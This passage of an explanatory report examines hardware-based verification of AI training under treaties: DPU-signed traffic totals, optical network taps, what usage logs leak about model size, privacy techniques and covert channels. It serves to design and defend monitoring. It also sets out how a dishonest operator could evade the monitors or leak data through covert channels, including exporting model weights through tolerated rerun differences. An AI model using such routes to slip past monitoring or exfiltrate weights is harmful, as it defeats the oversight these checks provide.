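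Speed is another obstacle, because the DPU must process every byte to hash traffic but not to count it. The paper estimates that a BlueField-3 can hash only about 10 gigabytes per second, because it lacks its predecessor's dedicated hashing circuit. One 400-gigabit port carries up to 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. The paper expects about 40 gigabytes per second from BlueField-4, but the accelerator links in each of NVIDIA's newest trays can carry 800, and that traffic does not appear to pass through the DPU. The other adapters would have to do the hashing, or the scheme would have to hash only a sample of the traffic.

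The paper's central engineering problem is that both witnesses observe packets, while the proof concerns tables of numbers. NCCL, NVIDIA's software for exchanges between accelerators, splits the tables differently depending on its settings, and in the ring method many packets carry partial sums. The Verifier needs a fixed rule for finding a given number in the traffic. That rule could come from a modified version of NCCL, a separate program that rearranges a copy of the data, or a special mode supplied by NVIDIA. Someone also has to specify how the DPU would send a continuous stream of signed hashes and replace its keys.

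### Repeatability, overhead and the 36-month estimate

A rerun has to reproduce every bit, or its hashes won't match. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because accelerators add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

Fixing the order slows training. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, the slowdown was 1.6 per cent for text passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent for passages of 8,192. They estimate a total overhead, including hashing, of about 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. This estimate extrapolates from one server to a cluster of thousands of chips, and it leaves out a common arrangement in which the accelerators in a server share the work of each layer. The repeatable settings the team found for exchanges between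 those accelerators lose 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth, and the replacement the team proposes does not exist yet.

A further complication is that faulty chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. By the paper's estimate, this would happen 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. A single such error looks the same as deliberate tampering.

The protocol covers only the initial training of dense models at one site. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres or traffic on NVLink inside a server. These are large exceptions, since according to the paper today's frontier models include mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

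Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips. Both the estimate and the claim in the paper's title that this is "possible" depend on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the half of training that calculates adjustments to the weights. Nobody has done this in the number format accelerators really use for a language model of even a million parameters. If it proves impractical, the researchers would have to redesign the protocol.

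### Hashing at the edge of the site

Cankaya and colleagues propose a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. A device on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world hashes everything that enters or leaves, removes hidden signals from the outgoing link, and sends the Verifier only the hashes. The Prover keeps the data. To check that the device sends nothing else, the Prover copies its output with a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that diverts some of the light in a fibre, and recomputes the hashes.

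The Verifier can later challenge any of the hashes. In Cankaya's working paper, the Prover then delivers the matching data to a sealed auditing environment inside its own site. The environment contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each reassembles the data, checks it against the hashes and has the declared job rerun on fast accelerators. These accelerators receive the inputs but not the answer the Prover claimed, so a compromised one can't copy it. A verdict leaves the environment only if the computers agree, and it may consist only of the list of hashes they checked. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature into a better choice.

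Random sampling keeps this manageable. If the Prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>3200</sup>, or about 96 per cent, however many records there are.

A tap at the site's boundary can detect a secret job when its results leave the site, but not while the job is running. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete device in hardware.

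According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the boundary is also the cheapest place for taps. He estimates that 256 GPUs serving a language model send out 385,000 tokens per second at about 250 bytes each, or less than 1 gigabit per second. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, he plans for 100 times as much, which requires about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. The total of $885,000 is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. This total covers only materials, and the actual traffic at such a boundary is still uncertain.

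### Taps inside the cluster

Traffic between accelerators is far heavier, so Cankaya would sample it. In his example, a group of 256 GPUs that costs $12 million exchanges up to 204.8 terabits per second with other groups. He would put a splitter on every fibre and have an optical switch select one fibre at a time at random. The tap would hash about 0.01 per cent of the traffic, or 20 gigabits per second, and the Prover could not predict which part. The equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 per cent of the group's price.

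Taps deeper in the network may require new optical parts, which raises the estimate to as much as 1.5 per cent of the data centre's cost. For the links to storage, Cankaya's article gives 0.3 to 0.5 per cent in its main text and 0.6 to 0.75 per cent in an appendix.

Splitters also weaken the light on the working link, and Cankaya considers it an open question whether enough would remain. They don't work on the copper cables inside many racks. Tapping those cables would need help from chip vendors and at least a year's preparation.

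Storing all the internal traffic is impractical, so the Prover would have to regenerate the sampled data exactly, which again requires repeatable computation. Alternatively, the taps could store the samples, but the Verifier's equipment would then hold parts of the Prover's computation. Both approaches could fail if the traffic is encrypted with keys that never leave the chips, because nobody could later decrypt the samples.

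The table compares a signed total with the two ways of collecting hashes inside a cluster or at its boundary.

| | Totals signed by DPU | Hashes signed by DPU | Hashes made by tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | How much data crossed the adapter, and when | That sampled traffic matches the declared work | The same, for the cables with taps |
| Estimated cost | No published estimate; mostly firmware and record-keeping | 2 to 10 per cent of training cost in the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and probably faster hashing hardware | By Cankaya's estimates, about 0.01 per cent of the site's cost at the boundary and 0.2 to 1.5 per cent between accelerators, plus the cost of reruns or proofs |
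| What the Verifier must trust | The DPU's manufacturer, firmware and keys | The same, plus the rerun or proof system | Its own tap, the guarding of the cables, and the rerun or proof system |

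## What usage totals reveal and how to reveal less

Signed totals prove less than signed hashes, but they look safer to share because a byte count contains no part of the model or its data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that reports of network traffic "do not disclose PII [personally identifiable information] or sensitive company data". They concede that the reports could leak something about the models, depending on who reads them, but expect this to be easy to prevent. They add that the operator could encrypt the traffic.

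Their claim is too strong. Encryption does not hide volume and timing, which can reveal how large a model is, how its developer spreads it over machines and how heavily customers use it. Monfared and colleagues set a higher standard, under which monitoring must not leak a model's architecture, its training data or an application's logic. Totals probably don't reveal training data, but they can reveal parts of the architecture. A log can avoid most of this leakage by reporting less, though each way of doing so weakens some test the Verifier may want to run.

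### What a reader could infer

| Secret | Clue in the records |
|---|---|
| Size of a model | Bytes that one copy sends in each training step |
| Layout of the cluster | Which adapters exchange data, and how much |
| Step time | Regular bursts, if the readings are frequent enough |
| Failures | Traffic that stops on many adapters at once |
| Launch date | The end of a long training run, then one-way transfers to the machines that serve users |
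| Demand | Traffic on the serving machines, hour by hour |
| Customers | Names or addresses of peers outside the site |

Failures are sensitive because they show how well a developer runs its cluster. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), Meta reported more than 400 unexpected interruptions, or more than seven a day, during a 54-day run training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. Five-minute records would show every stop that lasted longer than a few minutes, while a daily total would show only somewhat lower traffic.

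To convert a service's traffic into a number of tokens, a competitor needs to know how many bytes the service sends per token. The estimates in earlier sections range from 2 to 250, so any token total based on them would be rough. The competitor could get a better figure by buying access to the service and measuring a few answers. Even without that measurement, it could tell if traffic had doubled since the spring.

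### The size of a model from one step

Suppose a developer trains several copies of a model with the plain data-parallel method, using two-byte values and the ring method of exchange. Each copy then sends about four bytes per parameter in every step. If a reader learns that one copy sends 1.62 terabytes per step, the size of the model follows:

1.62 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 4 = 405 billion parameters

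A model this large is spread across many accelerators, so anyone reading the logs has to add up the traffic of all the adapters that serve one copy. The estimated parameter count also depends on how the copies exchange data. If the switches sum the gradients, each copy sends only two bytes per parameter, the figure that Sarbakysh and Moskvin use, and the same traffic implies 810 billion parameters. Fully sharded training sends about six bytes per parameter, so the estimate falls to 270 billion.

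An hourly total is less revealing. If a step takes ten seconds, an hour contains 360 steps and the copy sends 583 terabytes. Dividing by four gives 146 trillion, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of steps. The total does not show how to split that product:

| Step time | Steps per hour | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | 203 billion |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 405 billion |
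| 20 seconds | 180 | 810 billion |

Exact totals can also reveal how much traffic a single step produces. Suppose steps take seven seconds and each ends in a short burst of traffic. A five-minute window then contains either 42 or 43 bursts, and its total is either 68.04 or 69.66 terabytes. A reader who compares a few records can find the difference of 1.62 terabytes, which is the traffic of one step. Hourly totals differ by the same amount, but other traffic is more likely to hide it. If other traffic varies by 0.3 per cent of the total, it varies by 0.2 terabytes in five minutes and 2.5 terabytes in an hour.

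### Step time from the power supply

A reader who has only hourly totals may still be able to learn the step time from the cluster's power use. Accelerators draw much more power while they compute than while they wait for an exchange, so a training cluster's power use rises and falls with each step. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that grid-monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second.

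*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers step times of one to ten seconds for training on H100s. Someone who knows the hourly total above could infer from that range that the model has between 41 billion and 405 billion parameters. Measuring the power swings could narrow this to a single value. The paper calculates that the swing for 100,000 H100s would be 66.7 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from a grid operator.

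Power equipment may close this route. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw can fall by 80 per cent within milliseconds during an exchange, and describes a rack power supply that uses batteries and filters to spread the change over tens of seconds. The power drawn from the grid would then change only gradually, but a sensor between the power supply and the GPU would still pick up the swings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* mentions an earlier test by Gargiulo and Kulp that uses the current a GPU draws to detect each optimiser update, when training changes the weights. The time between updates is the step time.

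Verification proposals often combine several kinds of evidence, so a Prover might reasonably accept hourly byte totals and, separately, a power sensor, without noticing that together they reveal the size of its model.

Power readings also reveal some of the events that a log would show. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) lists job start-up, shutdown and failure among the causes of large power swings. If a rival can already see a Prover's power use, removing these events from the log would add little secrecy.

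### What experiments have recovered

The strongest evidence comes from a cloud provider's attempt to diagnose slow training jobs. Customers who rent clusters often keep the details of their jobs from the provider. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a system developed by the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, recovered many of those details from network flow records. Each record lists a transfer's source, destination, size, start time and duration.

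The system first groups GPUs that exchange data, since GPUs in different jobs don't need to communicate. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, which requires a map of the site. It found 19 separate jobs in one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the customers confirmed the result.

Next, LLMPrism works out how each job divides its model. Copies of the model that average their updates send large transfers of varying sizes at the end of each step. Machines that hold successive layers of one copy send each other smaller transfers of equal size. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, LLMPrism correctly classified every pair of communicating GPUs from one minute of data. It also reconstructed the timeline of a 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3 per cent.

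A reader with these results would have most of what the calculation above requires, although Jiang and colleagues did not try to infer the number of parameters. But their method depends on named endpoints and the time of each transfer, and a usage record with one total and a peer count for every five minutes contains neither.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify a type of model from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. Three devices took part in federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends updates to a central server. The eavesdropper tried to distinguish convolutional networks, common in image recognition, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was over 98 per cent when only known types appeared and up to 91 per cent in more open tests. An earlier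 trial by the same group, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025), reached 100 per cent with one classifier, but it ran on a single PC and had only 23 test recordings.

FLARE's recordings lasted 250 to 300 seconds, about as long as the windows proposed for usage records. But the eavesdropper knew the size and time of every packet in the window, and the models were tiny compared with those in an AI cluster. FLARE shows that encryption does not hide patterns in packet sizes and timing, though it provides little evidence about what a single total would reveal.

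*NVBleed* (2025) comes closer to a log of totals because its attacker repeatedly read a running byte counter on an NVLink connection between GPUs. The attacker also timed delays on the link and used both signals to identify which program another user was running, with F1 scores above 92 per cent on one two-GPU machine and above 97 per cent on another. In a separate test, the attacker tried to identify which of 50 animated characters the other user was rendering. The score stayed above 40 per cent even with one counter reading per second, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

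A five-minute window is 300 times longer than that. Nobody appears to have measured how much an attacker could learn about a large AI job from totals at that interval, so it is safest to assume that an attacker could learn anything they can calculate from them with simple arithmetic, such as a model's size once the step time is known.

### Longer windows

Lengthening the window hides short events. An hourly total hides most brief failures, and a daily total also hides the difference between day and night usage, which can show where a service's customers are.

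Averaging usage over longer periods mainly makes low-communication training harder to detect. A spike like those in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment could put 45 gigabytes into a five-minute window. Averaged over an hour, that is 12.5 megabytes per second, still far above the alarm level of 1 megabyte per second. Averaged over a day, it is 0.52 megabytes per second, so a run that exchanged updates only once a day would not set off the alarm.

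The adapter could avoid much of this loss by still counting in five-minute windows but reporting only two numbers per day: the total and the count for the busiest window. The spike would still be visible, but the times of day and most of the daily pattern would be hidden.

The Prover could also delay disclosure by depositing a commitment to each record immediately and opening it three months later. A competitor could no longer use the log to predict a launch, but the Verifier would learn of a violation three months late. That may be too late for a treaty meant to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes.

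### Peer counts in place of addresses

If records named every peer, a reader could apply a method like LLMPrism's grouping step and might recognise a customer's network among the addresses. Recording only a peer count removes the names, but then the Verifier cannot tell how far a job extends.

Replacing each address with its hash would not help much, because IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion values. An ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and look up the matches.

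A better compromise is to keep a separate total for traffic with machines outside the site. This would be a third total, added to the two suggested earlier to avoid false alarms, which cover traffic inside and outside a pod. The Prover would have to declare which machines belong to each pod, but not who uses them.

Exact byte totals can undo some of this protection. If two adapters communicate only with each other, the total one sends will closely match the total the other receives. A reader who sees two nearly identical 15-digit totals can guess that the machines are connected, even if neither record names the other machine.

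### Rounding

Rounding removes those matches and barely weakens a check that separates training from inference. If every adapter rounded its average rate up to the next whole megabyte per second, the text and image services in the July 2026 experiment would both appear as 1 megabyte per second, and ordinary training as 2,000 to 3,000. The text service could grow a hundredfold without changing its reported rate, so a competitor would learn very little about demand.

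Rounding up also suits an upper limit, because it never understates a Prover's traffic. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin's other alarm goes off at 2 gigabytes in an hour, an average of 0.56 megabytes per second, so it would not work with a log that reports everything below 1 megabyte per second as 1.

The same rounding barely protects a training run. If the true rate is 2,346.7 megabytes per second, the log reports 2,347, and the error is far too small to hide the model's size. Wide bands would hide it better. If the adapter reported only which two powers of ten the rate fell between, a reader who knew the step time could estimate the model's size only to within a factor of ten. The low-communication spikes would still fall two bands above the alarm level, but the Verifier could no longer check the traffic against the Prover's declared settings.

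The DPU should round the total before signing it, because otherwise the Prover would have to reveal the exact total to show that it had rounded correctly. If the adapter rounds its running total to the nearest 300 megabytes every five minutes, however, the error does not grow, so after a day a reader can work out the average rate to within about 4 kilobytes per second. Rounding each window separately avoids this but breaks the link between the last reading of one record and the first reading of the next, which helps to expose missing traffic. The record could keep that link by including a commitment to the exact readings and publishing only the rounded rate.

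### Reporting only that traffic is under the limit

The most private report shows only whether the traffic was under the limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes this approach for a wider range of rules. In its design, a processor attached to the accelerator has access to the workload and checks whether it follows the rule, so the developer doesn't have to share details of the model with auditors.

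Checking a byte limit takes a single comparison, which firmware on a DPU could easily make. But a Verifier who receives only "yes" cannot later tell whether a machine was idle or just under the limit, and cannot go back to old records if researchers discover a training method that needs less traffic. Commitments to the exact totals would let the two sides reopen selected records in a dispute.

The limit also has to stay fixed. If the Verifier could repeat the question with different limits, each answer could halve the range of possible totals, and 20 answers would narrow it to about a millionth of its original size. Petrie and Aarne would allow updates to the rules only with the approval of parties named in advance, and a similar arrangement could let the Prover refuse a series of limits chosen to work out the total.

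A single adapter can't answer this way if the limit applies to a group of machines. Someone has to add up their totals first, and the Verifier has to be sure the sum is correct without seeing each machine's total.

### Adding up totals that stay secret

Pedersen commitments make this possible. Unlike the hashes described earlier, they can be combined so that the result is a commitment to the sum. They use two public values, g and h, in a mathematical system where anyone can raise a value to a power but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the exponent. An adapter that has counted x bytes picks a random number r and computes

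C = g<sup>x</sup>h<sup>r</sup>

As in the hash commitments, the random number keeps x hidden. Multiplying the commitments of three adapters adds their exponents:

C<sub>1</sub> × C<sub>2</sub> × C<sub>3</sub> = g<sup>x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub></sup> h<sup>r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub></sup>

If the adapters counted 120, 310 and 95 gigabytes, the product of their commitments is a commitment to the total, 525 gigabytes. The Verifier can compute this product without learning the individual counts or the total.

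The Prover then has to show that the hidden sum is below the limit, say 600 gigabytes. It uses a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies in a certain range and reveals nothing else about it. Here the number is the unused allowance, 600 − 525 = 75 gigabytes, and the proof shows that it isn't negative.

One way is to write the allowance in binary. The Prover commits separately to each of 40 binary digits, enough for any number up to about 1.1 trillion, and proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) uses this kind of proof for single digits. The Verifier then checks that the 40 commitments, each weighted by its digit's power of two, combine into the commitment for the allowance. If the sum had exceeded the limit, the allowance would be negative and the proof would fail. This is because the exponents wrap round at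 a huge number, so an allowance of −1 would appear as a number with far more than 40 binary digits.

The work divides as follows:

- Each adapter counts its bytes, draws its random number and signs the commitment. It gives the total and the random number to a program run by the Prover.
- The Prover's program adds the totals and the random numbers, then produces the range proof.
- The Verifier checks the signatures, multiplies the commitments and checks the proof.

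The DPU therefore needs only a small addition to its firmware, and the heavier calculation can run on an ordinary server. The Verifier should do the multiplication itself, using its own list of adapters, because the Prover could otherwise leave one out. Both sides also need to choose g and h in a way that neither could manipulate, for example by deriving h from a public phrase. A Prover that knew which power of g equals h could make a commitment match any total.

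Biswas and Cormode prove that no scheme of the general kind they study can protect both sides if each has unlimited computing power. Pedersen commitments would hide the totals from any computer, but a Prover with a large enough quantum computer could deceive the Verifier by making the commitments match a false sum.

The range proof also depends on an accurate count. If one adapter missed 200 gigabytes, the true sum would be 725 gigabytes, but the proof that the sum was below 600 would still pass.

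Totaling usage over too many machines also weakens detection. If each of 1,000 pods may send 1 megabyte per second, a single site-wide limit would be 1,000 megabytes per second. Five pods could then exchange updates at 100 megabytes per second each while the others answered text requests, and the site would stay well under its limit. Enforcing a rule against training across pods therefore requires a separate proof for each pod.

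### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects individual contributors by adding random noise to a published total. It requires that the report would have been almost as likely if any one contributor had been absent. For a site that publishes its total customer traffic, the condition is

Pr(report with the customer) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(report without the customer)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means better protection. At ε = 1, no report can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the customer as without. Some versions allow a very small chance, δ, that this fails.

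The noise must be large enough to hide the largest contribution one customer could make. Suppose the site caps each customer at 2 terabytes per day and sets ε to 1. Laplace noise, a common method, then adds or subtracts 2 terabytes on average, and more than 6 terabytes about one day in 20. If the site carries 200 terabytes of customer traffic a day, the average error is 1 per cent.

Differential privacy works for a cloud provider with thousands of small customers. To hide a customer that accounts for half the traffic, the noise must be about half the total. At a site where a developer trains its own model, there may be only one contributor, and enough noise to hide its activity would make the log useless. Differential privacy can therefore hide who uses a site, but it is poorly suited to hiding the size of a developer's model.

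Even moderate noise can be much larger than a low alarm level. An error of 2 terabytes a day averages 23 megabytes per second, many times the experiment's limit. Ordinary training at 2 gigabytes per second adds 173 terabytes a day and would still stand out, but a low-communication training run might not.

Repeated reports weaken the protection because their noise averages out. A customer who sends 2 terabytes every day is hard to detect in a single report, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 terabytes. Over 30 reports, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.5 terabytes, and the customer's arrival becomes visible. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε add up, so 30 reports at ε = 1 have a total ε of 30, which guarantees practically no protection. To keep the total for a year of daily reports at 1, the site would have to add 365 times as much noise to each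 report, with an average size of about 730 terabytes.

The two sides also have to agree on who draws the noise. A dishonest Prover who drew it could pick a large negative number, report a total below the limit and blame chance, which Biswas and Cormode call a "smokescreen". A Verifier who drew the noise could subtract it and recover the exact total.

Biswas and Cormode solve this by having both sides contribute to a long series of coin tosses. For each toss, the Prover chooses a secret 0 or 1, commits to it and proves that the committed value is 0 or 1. The two sides then jointly generate a public random 0 or 1 that neither can control. If the public digit is 1, the Prover flips its secret digit. The result is fair because the public digit is random, and secret because the Verifier never sees the Prover's choice. The noise is the number of 1s in the resulting series. The Verifier can adjust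 the commitments to account for the flips, then multiply them to check that the Prover added exactly this noise to the committed total.

They designed the protocol for counts, in which each person adds 0 or 1. It could report how many customers used a site, but byte totals would need a modified version. Their formula requires about 2,400 coin tosses for ε = 1 and a δ of one in 10 billion, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 24 customers to the count.

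Noise can also make a site that follows a rule appear to break it. Biswas and Cormode mention that Alabama sued in 2021 over the use of differential privacy in census figures, citing the inaccuracies it caused. Two rival countries would have even more reason to argue over a violation that might be due to noise. A range proof avoids that dispute by testing the exact sum, so it is better for enforcing a fixed limit. Noise makes more sense for statistics that a cloud provider publishes about many customers, where nobody's compliance depends on a few terabytes.

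## Covert messages inside the log

The privacy measures in the last section assume that an adapter puts only its counts into a record. A Prover may doubt this, because someone else wrote the adapter's firmware. If the Verifier supplied it, or if the manufacturer answers to the Verifier's government, the firmware could steal a secret from the site and hide it in records with valid signatures and plausible totals. A reader who knew where to look could then find the secret. This hidden way of sending information is called a covert channel.

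A DPU is well placed for this kind of theft because it carries the server's traffic and, as NVIDIA's Argus service shows, can run software that reads the server's memory. In a guarded cluster, the DPU would have trouble sending stolen data out, because the Prover controls the network. The log would give it a route to the Verifier, which the Prover distrusts. Cankaya plans for a worst case in which the Verifier is a government working with all its companies to obtain the Prover's weights, code and training data.

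### A lesson from missile counting

Arms-control engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States considered in 1978 for letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the plan. Trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos at random. A Russian sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. But Simmons found that signatures could hide extra information, and ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. By 1998 he estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature.

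Some of the background is uncertain. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's doubts and suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman missile with the MX. The flaw in the signatures doesn't depend on which missile it was, and the two countries never used the scheme.

### Where a message could hide

A message can be hidden only in a part of the record whose correct value the Prover can't predict. In the 300-byte record described earlier, the Prover can predict 180 bytes, including the adapter's identity, the firmware measurement and the hash of the previous record. The other 120 bytes hold the latest counter readings, the number of peers, the active seconds and the signature.

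A message can be hidden in the low-order digits of the counts. At the average rate in the invented record, an adapter sends about 6 terabytes in five minutes. If the Prover can check that figure only to within 0.1 per cent, about 6 billion different totals would pass, enough to encode roughly four hidden bytes. The last digits of a precise timestamp can also carry a message, since they are just as hard to check.

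Random values leave more room for covert messages. NVIDIA (2025) lists elliptic-curve P-384 signatures for its adapters, and each such signature normally uses a new random value. Attestation replies can also carry hidden messages, in the device's own random bytes and in the free-form field that DMTF's *SPDM Specification* allows. The commitments that protect privacy can carry them too if the adapter picks the random number that hides its total.

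Even if every byte of a record is correct, the time it leaves the adapter or its position among the other records can also carry information. The order of 10,000 records alone could convey almost 15 kilobytes.

Finally, a device can leak information by failing on purpose. Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each deliberate fault, but the timing of the fault can leak more. If an adapter skips one record a day, the choice of which of the 288 windows to skip can encode about eight bits.

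### Keys, not weights

If every adapter at a site with 10,000 of them hid one byte in each record, the site's 2.88 million records a day would leak 2.88 megabytes. At that rate, leaking the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take about 770 years, but leaking a 32-byte encryption key would take about a second. A single compromised adapter could leak the key in 2 hours 40 minutes.

A key can be as valuable as the weights, because it would unlock an encrypted backup of the model if the Verifier's intelligence service had already copied one. Making the leak a thousand times slower would delay the site-wide theft of a key by only about 17 minutes.

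Cankaya is even stricter about the sealed auditing environment, where the Verifier's computers work directly on weights and customers' data. He thinks a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter there.

The Prover can't rule out a malicious device by examining the hardware. Anderson describes an older method for treaty sensors, in which one side builds several and the other takes some apart. But Cankaya points to researchers who built a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. The defences below therefore assume that the device is malicious and limit what it can send.

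### Removing the free choices

The first step is to give every record the same length and send it at the same point in each window, whether the adapter is busy or idle. The Prover's collecting program can do this by holding the records until the window closes and then releasing them in order of adapter number.

The message and the key must also fully determine the signature, so that the device can't hide information in it. Anderson recommends a deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. With a suitable fixed format, each message has only one valid RSA signature under a given public key, so the Prover can check with the public key alone that the signature contains no hidden message. Some versions of RSA add a random value, so the agreement would have to exclude them.

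Elliptic-curve signatures can also avoid fresh randomness by deriving the value from the message and the private key. But only someone with the private key can check that the device did so, and a Prover with that key could forge records. RSA would be safer. A 3,072-bit RSA signature takes up 384 bytes, which would lengthen the record from 300 bytes to 588, but the site would still send only 1.7 gigabytes a day.

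The random numbers in commitments are easier to deal with because the Prover can supply them. The Prover already learns them in the scheme described earlier, and choosing them doesn't help it change a committed total. The random bytes in attestation replies are harder to remove because they are part of the standard. One option would be to check those replies in the sealed auditing environment and release only the result.

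The receivers can supply the timestamps. Cankaya's network taps send no times, and the Prover and the Verifier each note when a hash arrives. The usage record also needs no clock reading, because it contains a window number and the Verifier's latest random value.

### Checking what leaves the site

The Prover should then recompute every record before it reaches the Verifier. This works well for hashes of traffic, because a Prover with its own copy of the data must get exactly the same result. Counts are harder to check. The Prover could compare an adapter's total with a counter on the switch at the other end of the cable, but the two devices may treat headers and damaged packets differently. Any difference the Prover tolerates could be used to encode a message.

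If the adapter rounded each five-minute total to a multiple of 300 megabytes, the 0.1 per cent tolerance would cover about 20 possible values instead of 6 billion, and each total could hide about four bits instead of four bytes. One adapter would then need around five hours to send a key. The channel would close completely only if the two counters had to agree exactly.

When the Verifier owns the device that produces the output, the Prover also has to know that it sees everything the device sends. A passive splitter on the outgoing fibre gives both sides the same signal. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, so it has no chip to corrupt and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

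The light itself could still carry a message, for example through small changes in wavelength or timing that the Prover's receiver ignores. Cankaya would therefore pass the signal through equipment that the Prover controls. This equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the same data with a new laser, in batches or at random times, which removes the original light and its timing.

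The Prover could now change the data on the way. To detect this, a second splitter, placed after the Prover's equipment, returns a copy to the Verifier's device, which compares the copy with the data it sent.

The Verifier has to send random values and challenges into the site, so it needs a one-way link in that direction. Cankaya suggests a link whose sending end has a laser but no receiver, and whose receiving end has no laser. The Prover can use splitters to confirm that no light travels backwards.

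Some faults will remain, so the two sides need to agree on how many to tolerate before investigating. An allowance that suits ordinary breakdowns may let too much information leak. If each omission conveyed one bit, the 14,400 allowed each day in the earlier example could leak 56 keys. A single adapter with the same allowance per adapter would need about six months to leak one key, or about three weeks if the timing of each omission conveyed eight bits.

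The Prover could obscure such a message by withholding some good records at random, but this would make the log less complete. It could also deposit only the Merkle root for each window, which would hide the empty places until the Verifier asks to open them. If the records to open were then chosen at random, the Verifier could not go straight to an adapter it had compromised. Neither measure would stop a leak spread across every adapter, because even a small sample would include many compromised records.

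### The Secure Gateway Device

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published the design for the boundary tap described earlier, which they named the Secure Gateway Device. It combines several of these defences. The device has to prevent the Prover from smuggling the results of a secret job past the tap, and also keep the Verifier's hashing chip from leaking the Prover's data along with the hashes.

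The device first rewrites the parts of each packet header that a sender can choose freely. Some of these values must be unpredictable for security, so neither side may choose them alone. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The two sides prepare these values in bulk and use them in strict order to avoid delaying each packet. The device then holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.

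A separate chip hashes the contents and sends the hashes through a timing stage that the Prover controls. Splitters let the Prover check the hashes and let the Verifier's chip check that the timing stage didn't alter them.

Correct hashes can also reveal secrets if each covers too little data. A hash of a single token from a chatbot's answer, with nothing unpredictable added, would be even easier to reverse than a hashed internet address, because there are only about 200,000 possible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

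The largest remaining leak runs from the Prover to the outside world. If the Verifier tolerates small differences when it reruns a language model, a Prover can hide data in them. The paper estimates this leak at 0.1 bits per token. A site with 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable computation would stop this leak. A Prover could also send data by faking breakdowns, but only about one kilobit a day.

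Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Off-the-shelf components make this plausible. The researchers calculate that a programmable chip priced at about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13 per cent of its logic.

The estimate does not cover a device ready for use in a treaty. The team's Python simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second, though other researchers have cleaned traffic at 100 gigabits per second with a reprogrammed network switch. Cankaya's working paper says a treaty would probably need the same functions built into the circuits of a programmable chip, which nobody has done yet.

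### What a DPU can use

A DPU inside the Prover's network needs less of this equipment than a tap owned by the Verifier. Its records already pass through the Prover's computers, which can delay them and send them on as new signals. The Verifier doesn't need a splitter to detect changes, because any change would invalidate the DPU's signature.

| Defence | With a DPU in the Prover's network | Separate hardware |
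|---|---|---|
| Fixed size and schedule | Firmware and the collecting program | None |
| Signatures without free randomness | New firmware, and perhaps a new chip if the current one can't sign this way | None if the chip supports it |
| Times set by the receivers | A record format without clock readings | None |
| Recomputation | The DPU can't check itself | A counter the Prover trusts, such as one on a switch |
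| Same output for both sides | The Prover relays the signed records | A splitter if the Verifier owns the sending device |
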